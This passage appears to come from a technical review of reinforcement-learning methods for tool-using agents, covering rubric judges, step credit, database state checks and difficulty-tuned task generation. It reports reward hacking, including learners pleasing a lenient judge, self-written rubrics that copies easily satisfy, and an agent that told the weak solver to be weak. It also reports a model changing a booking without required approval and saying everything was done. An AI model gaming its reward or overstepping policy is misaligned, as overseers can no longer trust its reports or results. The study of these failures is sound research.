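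Its trace has three steps of 100 tokens each: searching, canceling and paying. The first two steps have only passes, so their weight is 1. The payment step has two passes and a fail, so its weight is 2/3. Each token in the first two steps gets an advantage of 1.125, and each token in the payment step gets 0.75. Ordinary GRPO would have given all 300 tokens an advantage of 1, reinforcing the unauthorized payment as strongly as the correct search.

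Gandhi and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model on 90 tasks from AppWorld, a simulated environment with nine apps and a checker for each task. They withheld the checker's results from the rubric-trained versions. The table gives the percentage of test tasks each version solved.

| Reward used in training | Standard test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 69.4 | 49.7 |
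| AppWorld's checker | 80.0 | 59.9 |
| Fixed rubric | 81.1 | 60.5 |
| Fixed rubric with step credit | 81.9 | 59.4 |
| Rubric written partly from traces | 82.1 | 59.3 |
| Rubric written partly from traces, with step credit | 85.3 | 61.5 |

On the standard test, the two additions together gained 4.2 points over a fixed rubric, although each alone gained a point or less. Gandhi and colleagues explain that step credit needs criteria specific enough to identify particular steps. On the harder test, the full method beat the fixed rubric by only one point. The researchers didn't measure how much results vary between training runs, so a gap of that size may be noise. Even random rewards raised the standard score to 74.0, so some of the improvement doesn't depend on the judge's scores.

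Reading the traces lets the judge catch mistakes that nobody anticipated and recognize valid routes that the instruction didn't suggest. But the judge may mistake what the agent did for what the task required. If a rollout waives the 40-euro fee, the judge might add "explains the waiver clearly" as a criterion, which would reward breaking the airline's rules. The judge also can't learn from the traces about a requirement that every rollout ignored. If none of the six rollouts asks for the customer's agreement, that criterion probably has to come from the instruction.

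Another drawback is that a rollout's score depends on which criteria the other rollouts pass. If all six rollouts pass the first four rebooking criteria, DRACO drops those criteria, and the rollout that never asked for agreement scores −1 instead of 0.6. This doesn't change the rollouts' advantages within a group to which the same criteria apply, because GRPO standardizes the scores. But a closed loop also compares scores across tasks and rounds. A learner could improve steadily while its DRACO score stayed the same, so the loop needs a separate, fixed measure of progress.

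SynthAgent takes an intermediate approach. It draws its criteria partly from the teacher's traces and completes them before the learner begins, so the teacher's habits can influence the criteria but the learner's behavior can't.

### How often judges are right

Ding compared a GPT-4o judge's scores with human ratings of 300 pairs of traces from each of three agent benchmarks. The correlations were 0.74, 0.70 and 0.72 when the rubric scores were combined with the default average, and 0.79, 0.74 and 0.77 with the filter that sets a minimum on every dimension. GPT-4 without a rubric reached 0.64, 0.60 and 0.62. The rubric's advantage could come partly from the extra computation, so Ding also tested a judge that made the same number of calls but scored only helpfulness, fluency and safety. It reached 0.68 on the web-browsing benchmark, compared with 0.79 for the task-specific rubric with the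 filter. On a benchmark of software repairs, the rubric scores correlated at 0.77 with whether the repair passed its tests.

A correlation of 0.77 leaves about 40 percent of the variation unexplained. It also doesn't show whether the judge is too generous, because adding one point to every score wouldn't change the correlation. The extra point wouldn't affect GRPO either, since the group's mean would rise by the same amount. The harmful errors are those that favor a particular kind of behavior, and a correlation can't identify them.

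SynthAgent scored traces from 100 tasks six times and found that the scores became more consistent as training went on. This doesn't show that the scores were accurate, because a judge that always makes the same mistake would also be consistent.

Li and colleagues compared individual verdicts by model judges with human ones, though the verdicts were on messages from simulated customers, not agents' traces. The judges had to decide whether a message contradicted the available information or made an unsupported claim that could affect the task. In a sample of 120 messages, GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the humans' final decision on 76.7 percent and Claude Opus 5 on 80.0 percent. Two human reviewers both confirmed all 60 messages that the automatic process had accepted, but of the 60 it had flagged, one reviewer upheld only 32 and the other only 30. Flagged messages made up half the sample but only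 6 percent of all messages, so accuracy across all messages was probably higher.

In DRACO, by contrast, the learner was more lenient than GPT-5.4 when it judged its own rollouts. Gandhi and colleagues compared 60,689 of the learner's verdicts with GPT-5.4's, and 89.4 percent matched. A judge that passed everything would have matched 72.0 percent, so self-judging closed about 62 percent of the gap between that baseline and full agreement. The learner failed only 1.3 percent of the criteria that GPT-5.4 had passed, but it passed 30.4 percent of those that GPT-5.4 had failed. These figures measure agreement between two models, and they report no comparison of GPT-5.4 with human judges. A developer therefore can't assume that judges are generally lenient or strict, and has to check each one on the kind of criterion it will apply.

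### When the trace looks right but the database is wrong

Even a careful judge might pass a failed rollout if its only evidence is the agent's final message. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives an example in which a hotel guest asks for a quiet room. The agent looks up the reservation and reports that it has added the request, but the special requests field is still empty.

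ThinkingBox is a test environment in which agents serve simulated customers and employees, using tools that change real database records. Its benchmark has 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance, and staff support at a bank and a consulting firm. After each rollout, a program compares the database with the correct final state and reports wrong values, missing changes, and changes that nobody asked for.

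Li and colleagues used these results to measure how often a failed rollout looks finished, across 79,853 failures by 12 models. In 85 percent, the agent ended with a completion marker and no open question. In 81 percent, it had also called a tool that changes records, and in 67 percent the last tool response also contained no explicit error. The database comparison found wrong values in 78 percent of the failures, unwanted changes in 43 percent and missing changes in 25 percent.

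A judge with a rubric reads much more than the last few messages, so these figures don't measure its error rate. In a separate breakdown of 14 models' failures, an average of 80 percent involved a tool error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful lookup from which the agent never recovered. A judge that reads the whole trace has a fair chance of noticing these failures. The harder cases are the 10 percent in which the agent changed something but left the database in the wrong state. Suppose a customer has two bookings on Tuesday and the agent cancels the wrong one. The tool reports success, and the subgoal "Cancel the Tuesday ticket" appears to be met. To spot the error, the judge has to work out which booking the customer meant.

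The database check has the opposite weakness. In 477 of the 507 tasks, it doesn't cover the agent's final message, so an agent can make the correct change, describe it wrongly and still pass. The other 30 tasks add a narrow question for a judge. For the quiet room, a program compares the records, and the judge decides only whether the reply says that the request is subject to availability. This division seems sensible because the records hold exact values, while the agent could word that statement in many ways.

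### How a learner comes to satisfy the judge instead of doing the task

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns a higher score, including behavior that the judge wrongly rewards. Suppose all eight rebooking rollouts charge the customer without asking, but two end with the sentence "As agreed, I have charged your card", and the judge accepts this as proof of consent. If the scores are otherwise equal, training reinforces these two rollouts and discourages the other six. The sentence becomes more common in later rollouts, although the learner still never asks. Once every rollout contains it, they all pass the criterion, and the judge's scores can no longer correct the behavior.

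This can happen without any intent on the learner's part if the judge makes a systematic mistake and some rollouts happen to benefit from it. A lenient judge creates more such opportunities, so the 30.4 percent of wrongly passed criteria in the self-judging experiment is a concern. Over many rounds, the effect can also reach the task generator if its instructions depend on the same scores.

The DRACO experiments provide indirect evidence about the effects of training on a fixed rubric. The rubric had 21 criteria, and within about 25 of the 100 training steps the learner was passing around 95 percent of them, so the score could hardly distinguish a good rollout from a better one after that. The final model still failed 19 percent of the tasks in the standard test. Gandhi and colleagues also applied the fixed rubric to rollouts from the full DRACO method, which had trained on other criteria.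 DRACO's learner had a pass rate of 91.3 percent, compared with averages of 94.8 and 95.8 percent for the two learners trained on the fixed rubric, but it solved more of the test tasks.

This shows that a near-perfect rubric score can stop tracking success, but it doesn't prove that the learner was gaming the judge. The learner may have met the 21 criteria honestly and failed because the rubric omitted something important. Training on the fixed rubric also improved the success rate by 11.7 points, so most of what it learned was probably useful. A developer could measure gaming directly by running a checker on the training rollouts without using its results as a reward. If the share of rollouts that pass the rubric but fail the checker rises during training, the learner is getting better at satisfying the judge than at doing the task.

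The danger is greater if the same model writes the rubric and does the work. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) train an agent that splits a task into parts and delegates them to copies of itself. The agent writes a rubric for each part before the copy begins and later scores the result. They argue that if the overall task reward also trained the rubric writing, the agent could learn to write criteria that its copies easily satisfy. Rubric scores would then rise even if the work did not improve.

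### Tying the score to real outcomes

The most direct remedy is to reward the final state and avoid using a judge wherever possible. *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) describes a traveler who wants to exchange a suite for a cheaper room. Company policy requires a manager's approval first, but a model with 27 billion parameters made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts. It also refunded money and told the traveler everything was done. After 50 steps of reinforcement learning on tasks outside the benchmark, with ThinkingBox's checks as the reward, the model left the booking unchanged in all 20 attempts. Across the benchmark, its average success rate rose from 51.7 to 60.8 percent, and the number of tasks it solved in all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107.

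State checks aren't always available, and they restrict the choice of tasks. Each ThinkingBox task must have a single correct final state, which rules out workflows with several defensible outcomes. State checks also give sparse rewards, so Li and colleagues had to choose training tasks that the model solved sometimes but not always, and in the main run they replaced groups in which every rollout had the same result. On AppWorld, even the fixed rubric was a slightly better reward than the checker.

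A developer can also combine the checker and the rubric. For example, a simple reward is V + 0.5 × the rubric score, where V is 1 if the rollout passes the checker and 0 if it fails, and the rubric score lies between 0 and 1. Rollouts that pass then get at least 1, and those that fail get at most 0.5. The judge can still distinguish between two failures, but persuasive text can't raise a failed rollout's reward above a successful one's.

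Adding a second judge is easier but less reliable, because two models may make the same mistakes. In the audit of simulated customers, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 agreed immediately on 97 percent of the messages and debated the rest for up to five rounds. Their final verdicts matched the human decisions in 78.3 percent of the sample, slightly less often than Claude Opus 5 alone. Their agreement was also weak evidence that a flag was correct. Both judges had independently flagged 89 percent of the messages that ended up with a flag, but the human reviewers upheld only about half of the flags they checked.

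Asking one judge several times also helps less when the judge repeats its errors. For self-judging, Gandhi and colleagues let the learner reason before each verdict and passed a criterion only if three separate calls all passed it. If a single call wrongly passes 30.4 percent of failed criteria, three calls would wrongly pass only 2.8 percent if their errors are independent, but still 30.4 percent if the model makes the same error every time. The learner trained this way solved 81.1 percent of the standard test tasks, compared with 85.3 percent for the one trained with GPT-5.4 as judge. Self-judging reduced the cost of judging from $1,607 to $316, so some developers may accept the lower score.

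Lyu and colleagues instead train the rubric writer against verified outcomes. At the point where the agent delegates a subtask, they copy the environment and run several rollouts of that subtask. A program or an external judge decides which ones succeeded. The agent's rubric, which it wrote beforehand, also scores each rollout. For every pair of a success and a failure, the rubric writer incurs a loss:

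loss = max(0, δ − score of the success + score of the failure)

The loss is zero only if the successful rollout scores higher than the failed one by at least the margin δ. Suppose δ is 0.1 and a rubric for rebooking gives most weight to "confirms the change politely". A successful rollout with the correct charge of 90 euros scores 0.6, and a failed one with a charge of 230 euros but a friendlier message scores 0.7. The loss is 0.1 − 0.6 + 0.7 = 0.2. If the agent writes a rubric that gives most weight to the correct charge, the scores might become 0.9 and 0.4, and the loss falls to zero. Like GRPO, this method works only when a group contains both successes and failures, because otherwise there are no pairs to compare.

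Lyu and colleagues tested the effect of training the rubric writer, using a 4-billion-parameter model in two text-based environments. The success rate rose from 72.3 to 74.8 percent in a crafting game and from 51.1 to 60.3 percent in an environment where several agents have to coordinate. The larger gain is harder to interpret because a language model judged the subtasks in that environment, and the rubric writer may have inherited its errors. A program checked the final results in both environments, so the improvement itself was real. The method also needed far fewer calls to the external judge than an earlier one that used the judge to reward every subtask directly.

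Another version added a reward for rubrics that spread the scores widely, on the theory that a useful rubric should distinguish between rollouts. Success in the crafting game fell to 65.8 percent, below the result with no rubric training. Spread doesn't measure whether the right rollouts get the higher scores, so a rubric that gives 0.9 to a success and 0.1 to a failure has the same spread as one that reverses them.

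Ranking teaches the rubric writer to distinguish successes only from the failures that appear in the sampled rollouts, so the learner may later find a new way to earn credit without succeeding. Lyu and colleagues therefore keep training the rubric writer alongside the learner, using two of every twenty updates for it. They acknowledge that the agent could still game its own rubrics, especially where verified outcomes are scarcer or less accurate than in their two environments.

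## Using scores to set the difficulty of a task

A developer can also use rollout scores to judge whether a task suits the learner. In the simplest case, GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward, the developer can determine a task's usefulness from its solve rate.

### When a task gives no signal

GRPO learns nothing from a task when every rollout gets the same reward. If the learner solves a task with probability p and makes n independent rollouts, all of them succeed with probability pⁿ and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that a group gives no signal is therefore

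pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ

For a task that the learner always solves (p = 1) or never solves (p = 0), this equals 1 however many rollouts the developer pays for. Between these extremes, it depends strongly on p:

| Solve rate | No signal, 8 rollouts | No signal, 16 rollouts | No signal, 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.25 or 0.75 | 10% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
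| 0.05 or 0.95 | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 92% | 85% | 53% |

More rollouts help, but they take a lot of compute. A task with a solve rate of 0.05 needs 45 rollouts before the chance that none succeeds falls to 10 percent. If the generator can make the task easier and raise the solve rate to 0.25, eight rollouts are enough.

Among groups of attempts with mixed results, those split evenly between success and failure contribute the most to training. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls the problems that a learner almost never solves the "dead zone". On the paper's set of hard reasoning problems, the learner with ordinary GRPO solved only about 35 percent at least once in 16 attempts.

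Empty groups are common in tool-use training too. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found that up to 80 percent of prompts gave no signal. *Selective Rollout* (2026) found that about 40 percent of the rollouts in a training batch had zero advantage. These rollouts also make the update smaller, because the loss is an average over the whole batch. If half the rollouts have zero advantage, the gradient is half as large as it would be without them.

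Such tasks may do some harm. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) sorted training prompts by how much the rewards varied within each group. As this variation increased, the part of the gradient that came from the rewards grew, while the part that came from regularization, including the penalty for moving away from the reference copy, stayed the same. Regularization therefore dominates the update on prompts with little variation, and the researchers argue that this pushes an agent toward stock reasoning that ignores the details of its task.

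All of this applies to plain GRPO, but *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes variants that avoid empty groups. DAPO replaces them with newly sampled groups, and RL-ZVP computes advantages from the learner's uncertainty about each token, even when all rewards are equal. Replacing groups still requires more rollouts, so a supply of well-chosen tasks remains useful.

### What graded scores change

A rubric can distinguish between rollouts that all fail. Suppose eight rebooking rollouts fail the checker. Four find the flights and then stop, which scores 0.125 under SynthAgent's formula. The other four charge 230 euros instead of 90 and score 0.625. The mean score is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so the advantages are −1 and +1. Training then reinforces the four higher-scoring rollouts, including their wrong charge, unless a method such as DRACO's step credit lowers the weight of the payment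 step.

When scores give partial credit, a task can be useful for training even if the learner never solves it. Its usefulness depends on how much the learner's scores vary between attempts and whether that variation reflects real differences in quality.

Small variations in score are less trustworthy because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which magnifies judging errors. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) points out that with pass-or-fail rewards and at most 16 rollouts, a mixed group has a standard deviation of at least 0.24. The maximum is 0.5, so the division changes the relative weight of two mixed groups by at most a factor of about two. Graded scores have no such minimum. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that omitting the division improved results when rewards were dense and noisy.

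A developer can estimate how much variation the judge alone would produce. If its errors on separate criteria are independent and have variance τ², then according to *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) the variance of the total score is

τ² / M, where M = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

and w is the weight of each criterion. M equals the number of criteria if the weights are equal, and is smaller if they are not. Suppose the error on one criterion has a standard deviation of 0.3. With 13 equal criteria, the noise in the total is about 0.08. With five criteria, one of weight 10 and four of weight 1, it is about 0.22. A difference of 0.1 between two rollouts might mean something under the first rubric but very little under the second.

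*Judging the Judges* (2026) deals with noise one rollout at a time. When two judges disagree strongly about a rollout, the method replaces its reward with the mean reward of the other rollouts, which makes its advantage zero. This may remove much of the apparent variation in a group, so a developer should measure a task's difficulty after this step.

### Autodata's inner loop

Autodata, the system from Meta, uses scores to adjust each task before training begins. Its generator is a model called the challenger, which writes questions about computer-science papers. The weak solver, with 4 billion parameters, is the model that will later train on the questions. The strong solver belongs to the same model family and has 397 billion. Kulikov and colleagues run the following steps for each paper:

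1. The challenger reads the paper and writes a short context, a question, a reference answer and a rubric with weighted criteria.
2. A verifying model rejects the draft if the context gives away the answer, the question tests only recall, or the rubric is badly formed.
3. The weak solver answers three times, and a judge scores each answer against the rubric. An average of 0.5 or more means that the question is too easy.
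4. Otherwise the strong solver also answers three times. It must average at least 0.65 and beat the weak solver by at least 20 points.
5. If a draft fails any test, the challenger receives the rejected questions with their scores and the reasons for rejection, and writes a new question from a different angle.

Running the weak solver first saves money because most rejected drafts never reach the strong one. The challenger needed an average of 6.59 rounds for each accepted question. Of 880 failed rounds, 80 percent failed because the weak solver scored too high and 13 percent because the strong solver couldn't answer reliably.

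The first draft was usually a broad question about the paper's main idea, which a small model can answer plausibly from general knowledge. The challenger's instructions warn against questions of the form "explain why X works", on which weak models score around 74 percent. Later drafts were about particular steps of an algorithm or the results of removing one component. In an example from Kulikov and colleagues' earlier account of the system, the first five drafts failed, and on the sixth the weak solver scored 48 percent and the strong one 93 percent.

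The table compares questions written in a single pass with those the loop accepted. The columns on legal questions come from a second experiment.

| | Computer science, single pass | Computer science, accepted | Legal, single pass | Legal, accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak solver's mean | 0.677 | 0.458 | 0.159 | 0.283 |
| Strong solver's mean | 0.696 | 0.772 | 0.717 | 0.698 |
| Gap | 0.019 | 0.314 | 0.558 | 0.415 |
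| Spread of the weak solver's scores on one question | not given | not given | 0.079 | 0.126 |
| Mean number of rounds | 1 | 6.59 | 1 | 4.98 |

The figures for accepted questions partly reflect selection, because three answers give only a rough average and a challenger that keeps trying will sometimes get a question through by luck. A second test showed that the computer-science loop did produce harder questions. The untrained weak solver averaged 0.366 on 100 held-out questions from the loop, compared with 0.630 on 100 single-pass questions.

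The difficulty test was less reliable for Autodata's science questions, which have checkable answers. To pass, a question must be answered correctly at most once in four attempts by the weak solver and at least three times by the strong solver. When Kulikov and colleagues later tested the untrained weak solver on held-out questions of this kind, it answered 52 percent correctly. A question that it answers correctly half the time has a 5 in 16 chance of passing the weak-solver test, so repeated drafting could let many such questions through. Different limits on answer length might also explain part of the discrepancy. A solve rate near one half suits GRPO very well, so the mistake would be harmless if most questions were close to the average. However, solve rates varied widely, and the weak solver failed all eight attempts on 19 percent of the questions.

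### Legal questions that started too hard

For each legal question, the challenger takes a principle from a court opinion or other legal document, invents a client with a related problem, and writes the question in the client's voice. The single-pass legal questions were too hard for the weak solver, the opposite of the problem in computer science. It averaged only 0.159, and on many questions four or five of its five answers scored zero.

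The computer-science thresholds would not have detected this. The average single-pass legal question meets all three, with a strong score above 0.65, a weak score below 0.5 and a gap of 56 points. Kulikov and colleagues therefore used a judge with no fixed thresholds. It reads the scores of all five weak and three strong answers, looks for patterns, and decides whether the question could be useful for GRPO training. For example, if the weak solver keeps reciting the same general rule, the judge may tell the challenger to ask how the rule applies to the client's facts.

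The loop raised the weak solver's mean score to 0.283 and hardly changed the strong solver's, so the gap between them narrowed. But the standard deviation of the weak solver's scores on the same question rose from 0.079 to 0.126. This spread is more relevant than the gap because GRPO compares the learner's answers only with one another. A question on which the weak solver always scores 0.45 and the strong solver scores 0.80 meets every computer-science threshold, but it gives GRPO no training signal because the weak solver's scores are all the same.

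The aim is therefore to produce a spread of scores that the learner can learn from, and making questions harder is only one way to do that. Some of the increase in spread could be noise. With the judging error assumed above and 17 equally weighted criteria, noise alone would give a standard deviation of about 0.07, close to that of the single-pass questions. The standard deviation for the accepted questions is clearly higher, which suggests that at least part of their spread reflects differences in answer quality.

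The challenger could also raise low scores by making the rubric more lenient. It might replace "states the correct deadline" with "mentions a deadline", and the weak solver would earn credit without knowing any more law. The judge's instructions describe this as gaming and tell it to look for vaguer wording and lower weights. The average number of criteria fell only from 18.6 to 17.3, so the challenger didn't simply delete the difficult ones, but it could still have loosened their wording.

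### What the strong solver proves

If Autodata used only the weak solver, a question with missing information would look like a good hard question. The strong solver's success, like a teacher's successful trace, is evidence that a capable model can find a good answer from the question and context.

The evidence is weaker than it looks because a solver succeeds just by scoring well on the challenger's own rubric, which may be wrong. Suppose the generator in the airline example wrongly believes that the 40-euro fee doesn't apply when the new fare is higher, and writes a checker that accepts only a charge of 50 euros. If the strong solver shares this belief, it charges 50 euros and passes. A weak solver that follows the airline's rules charges 90 euros and fails. The gap between their scores is large, but training on the task would teach the learner to break the rules. Such errors are more likely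 when the models have similar training, and in Autodata a single model, Kimi-K2.6, writes the questions and rubrics and judges the answers.

The scores also miss other defects. More than 10,000 papers yielded 2,800 questions that met the acceptance criteria, but a final check with the verifying model left 1,300. The check removed questions that referred to details of the paper the solver couldn't see, gave too little context or had malformed rubrics. Kulikov and colleagues also report that the agent directing the loop sometimes tried to cheat by telling the weak solver in its prompt to be weak, which creates a gap without changing the question. Restricting what the agent could do partly solved the problem.

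Autodata rejects every task that both solvers fail, which includes some sound tasks as well as the impossible ones. How many sound tasks it loses depends on the strong solver. In *Embodied First Exam* (2026), a set of tests for agents that control robots, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon between them solved 64 tests that GPT-6 Astra failed, although all three were among the strongest agents. GPT-6 Astra's success rate on the core tests also varied with the software that ran it: 34 percent in one program and 22 percent in another. A single strong solver's failure is therefore poor evidence that a task is impossible.

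A developer who is training one of the best models may have no stronger solver to use. Kulikov and colleagues suggest that the same model could serve as both the weak and the strong solver if the strong version gets more computing time or extra information. *E-Bench* (2026) instead gives the advantage to the generator, which can query the whole database and run code while writing a task. The solver sees only the request and the ordinary tools. The generator can therefore establish the correct outcome without being a better model, but someone still has to confirm that the outcome is reachable with the ordinary tools.

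### From questions to long tool-use traces

All of Autodata's experiments use question-answering tasks without tools. The solver reads a text and writes an answer, so there is no environment to reset or series of actions to score. Kulikov and colleagues name tasks for agents as future work.

The weak solver also stays fixed while the loop produces the data. If training later raises a task's solve rate from 0.5 to 0.95, the chance that eight rollouts give no signal rises from under 1 percent to 66 percent. Liu and colleagues observed prompts moving between useful and useless as the learner improved during tool-use training, and concluded that filtering once before training is unreliable.

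Repeating the measurement takes little compute for short answers but a lot for long traces. *Agent World Model in the Wild* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) generates tasks for agents that use websites, tool servers and a command line on a simulated personal computer. In one task, the agent must compare an inventory with a product sheet, put the right surge protector in a shopping cart and notify a colleague. An attempt at a task takes an average of 81 tool calls and 4.1 million input tokens. Much of that input is the growing record of the attempt, which the model rereads at each step.

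These figures can be used to estimate roughly how many tool calls and tokens Autodata's loop would need for such tasks. With 6.59 rounds per accepted task, three attempts each time a solver runs and the same pattern of rejections, each accepted task would need about 19 attempts by the weak solver and 5 by the strong one. This assumes that in the 7 percent of failed rounds with no stated reason for failure, the verifying model stopped the round before either solver ran. The 24 attempts would take about 1,900 tool calls and 98 million input tokens. 2,800 accepted tasks would take about 270 billion input tokens, excluding the generator, the judge and the sources that never produced an accepted task.

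Wang, Wu and colleagues use fewer attempts. Six agents, built from combinations of three models and six agent programs, try each draft, three of them with a hint. The system accepts the draft only if at least one of the six succeeds and at least one of the three without a hint fails. Drafts must also pass tests of the checker. Using different agents makes the result depend less on one model's strengths, but a success with a hint is weaker evidence, like a QUEST teacher's success on its second attempt. Even with this smaller test, the generator itself used 69.8 million input tokens per accepted task, over an average of 2.5 rounds of revision.

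The six agents were much stronger than the models that would train on the tasks, so the tasks were too hard for those models. The larger model, with 35 billion parameters, succeeded in 5.7 percent of attempts, and the smaller one, with 4 billion, succeeded in 0.38 percent. In groups of four rollouts, about 82 percent of the larger model's groups and 98.5 percent of the smaller model's would have contained no success. Autodata avoids this mismatch by testing its questions on the model that will train on them.

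Wang, Wu and colleagues responded by first fine-tuning both learners on a teacher's successful traces. They then used GRPO with a reward that gives partial credit:

reward = min(1, V + 0.1 × share of checks passed)

V is 1 if the rollout passes every check and 0 otherwise. Badly formed tool calls receive an additional penalty. The factor of 0.1 keeps the reward for every failure far below the reward for a success, but dividing by the standard deviation cancels this factor in a group where every rollout fails. For the larger learner, removing the partial credit lowered the average score on eight benchmarks from 53.4 to 51.2, and omitting the fine-tuning lowered it to 48.1, so the fine-tuning seems to have mattered more than the partial credit.

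The researchers also tested the difficulty requirement by fine-tuning the smaller model on traces from tasks produced with and without it. The model's average score on four benchmarks was 31.9 with the requirement and 26.4 without. Fine-tuning doesn't depend on mixed results, so empty groups can't explain this difference. Traces from harder tasks may contain more useful behavior for the model to learn.

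Other methods keep difficulty up to date with less computation. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) describes a tool-use system that makes a task harder only after a solver succeeds at it reliably, and builds the harder version from the existing task and environment. *GRADS* (2026) generates tasks at several levels of difficulty and reports that a weak, a medium and a strong model each scored lower at each harder level. If this order is stable, a developer could test the current learner on only a sample of tasks from each level. Harder levels still take more computation to produce because the generator needs more rounds of exploration.

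GRPO training also provides current solve rates without extra rollouts. Liu and colleagues skip a prompt if every rollout succeeded in the previous one or two passes through the data. For most of training in their multi-turn experiments, more than 90 percent of the prompts solved in every rollout were solved in every rollout again on the next pass. Skipping them saves rollouts on tasks that have become too easy, but harder tasks are still needed to replace them.

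## Turning failures into instructions for the next round

A solve rate can show that the learner is weak at changing flights, but not which mistake it makes or what the next flight-change tasks should contain. Yang, Ping and colleagues call this the feedback-to-decision gap. If the generator's weights stay the same, the learner's results can influence new tasks only through the generator's input, such as a description of the failures, example traces or a budget for each type of task.

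### Dividing the budget

Suppose the airline's developer can generate 1,000 new tasks of three types. The learner solves 90 percent of flight changes with equal fares and 50 percent of those with a fare difference. It never solves group changes, because the generator left group fares out of the database.

An obvious rule gives each type a share proportional to its failure rate, 1 − p, where p is the solve rate. The three failure rates are 0.1, 0.5 and 1, which add up to 1.6. Another rule uses p(1 − p), the variance of a pass-or-fail result, which is highest when p is one half. The three types then have weights of 0.09, 0.25 and 0, which add up to 0.34.

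| Task type | Solve rate | Share by failure rate | Share by p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal fares | 0.9 | 6% | 26% |
| Fare difference | 0.5 | 31% | 74% |
| Group changes (broken) | 0 | 63% | 0% |

The failure-rate rule assigns 625 of the 1,000 tasks to a type that nobody can solve. The variance rule assigns none to it, but can also assign none to a type that is merely very hard. If the group changes were sound and the learner solved 2 percent of them, 16 rollouts would contain no success 72 percent of the time, and the type would get no tasks. Even if the success rate were measured exactly, the type would get only about 5 percent of the tasks.

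A developer can tell the two cases apart by having a teacher attempt a few of the tasks, and can reserve a small share of tasks for task types with a solve rate of zero.

### CoEvolve's three signals

CoEvolve, the system of Yang, Ma and colleagues, takes its feedback from the rollouts that GRPO training already produces. Training begins with 100 synthetic tasks and runs for 120 steps, and the system adds new tasks every 10 steps. It looks for three signals:

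```
Forgetting   current score < 0.5, and at least one of the
             last W scores on the task (or task type) ≥ 0.5

Boundary     among the K rollouts of one task in this step,
             at least one scores > 0.5 and at least one < 0.5

Rare         0 < c / N < θ / 100, once N ≥ N_min
             c = times this action pattern has occurred
             N = number of patterns recorded so far
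```

The forgetting signal is meant to detect skills the learner has lost, but chance can also trigger it. Suppose the learner's solve rate on a task has always been 0.5 and the window holds four earlier scores. The probability of at least one earlier success and a failure now is (1 − 0.5⁴) × 0.5, or 47 percent. Comparing average solve rates over two periods would be less sensitive to chance.

The boundary signal appears whenever a GRPO group has mixed results. All the traces in the group then go to the next stage, including the successful ones.

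A task that the learner has never solved can't trigger the boundary signal, and it can trigger the forgetting signal only if the learner has succeeded on other tasks of its type. In this respect CoEvolve behaves much like the p(1 − p) rule. It is unlikely to generate many new tasks from impossible ones, but it also generates few from very hard tasks unless they contain an unusual action pattern.

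The rare signal marks such patterns. If θ is 5 and 40 of 1,000 recorded patterns combine a voucher and a card payment, their share is 4 percent, so CoEvolve marks every trace that contains the pattern. The learner may have handled the payment perfectly, so this signal measures lack of practice more than failure. Yang, Ma and colleagues describe rare patterns as ones that recur across several traces, but their formula also includes patterns that occur only once.

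Boundary signals were the most common, making up 51 percent of signals on AppWorld and 46 percent on the Berkeley benchmark, but the forgetting signal had the largest effect. Removing it lowered the average success rate on the two benchmarks from 49.4 to 45.2 percent, while removing either of the others lowered it to about 47.2 percent. One possible reason is that GRPO already learns directly from tasks with mixed results, so more such tasks add less. The differences are small enough that variation between training runs may also contribute.

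### From a marked trace to a new task

A signal identifies a trace but doesn't explain what went wrong in it. A larger model, Qwen3-Max, therefore reads the whole trace and fills in a form. For the rebooking rollout that charged 230 euros, the form might read:

```
Summary           Moved a Tuesday booking to Thursday, charged 230 euros
Failure cause     Charged the whole new fare and ignored the old ticket
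Instability       Correct when fares are equal, wrong when they differ
Focus on          Changes where the customer has already paid part
Objectives        Try changes to cheaper and more expensive flights
Do not repeat     Charging before working out the total
```

The form then becomes part of the instructions for exploring the environment, which also depend on the signal. After a forgetting signal, the model practices the same operations with other parameters and builds up from simple to complex uses. After a boundary signal, it varies the parameters slightly to find what separates success from failure. After a rare signal, it looks for edge cases and variants of the same situation.

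Before writing a task, the model starts several separate runs from the same instructions, acts in the environment step by step, and records each action with its result. Another model call then groups these records and condenses them into a request and a sequence of actions that should fulfill it. This is backward generation aimed at a particular weakness. If the form suggests changing to a cheaper flight but the database contains none, the model finds this out when it searches.

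In one AppWorld task produced this way, the agent must like every song in a music queue that the user hasn't already liked. It has to retrieve two lists, compare them and change only some of the records. On the Berkeley benchmark, the generated tasks tended to have more steps than the originals. Yang, Ma and colleagues attribute this to the feedback, but their instructions for distilling tasks specify at least three steps and as many as possible, which could lengthen tasks even without feedback.

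Before a task enters training, an agent receives the request together with the proposed actions and tries to carry it out. CoEvolve accepts the task if the agent completes it, or if the agent fails but the environment returns a positive reward.

The second condition can keep a valid task that the agent doesn't quite finish, but partial reward doesn't prove that full success is possible. Suppose a checker gives 0.25 for finding the customer's booking, but the Thursday flight is missing from the database. The agent finds the booking and earns 0.25, so the impossible task enters training even though the agent failed. CoEvolve's training uses rewards of 0 or 1. If validation uses the same rewards, a failed execution with a positive reward is one that the judge marked as a failure and the environment scored as a success, and the rule keeps the task.

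Removing validation lowered success from 63.0 to 58.5 percent on the Berkeley benchmark and from 35.7 to 27.4 percent on AppWorld, about the level that fixed synthetic tasks alone had reached. The experiment removed the whole validation step, so it doesn't show whether accepting failed executions helped or hurt. On AppWorld, the twelve feedback steps took about 10 percent of total training time.

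### LoopTool checks the label before blaming the learner

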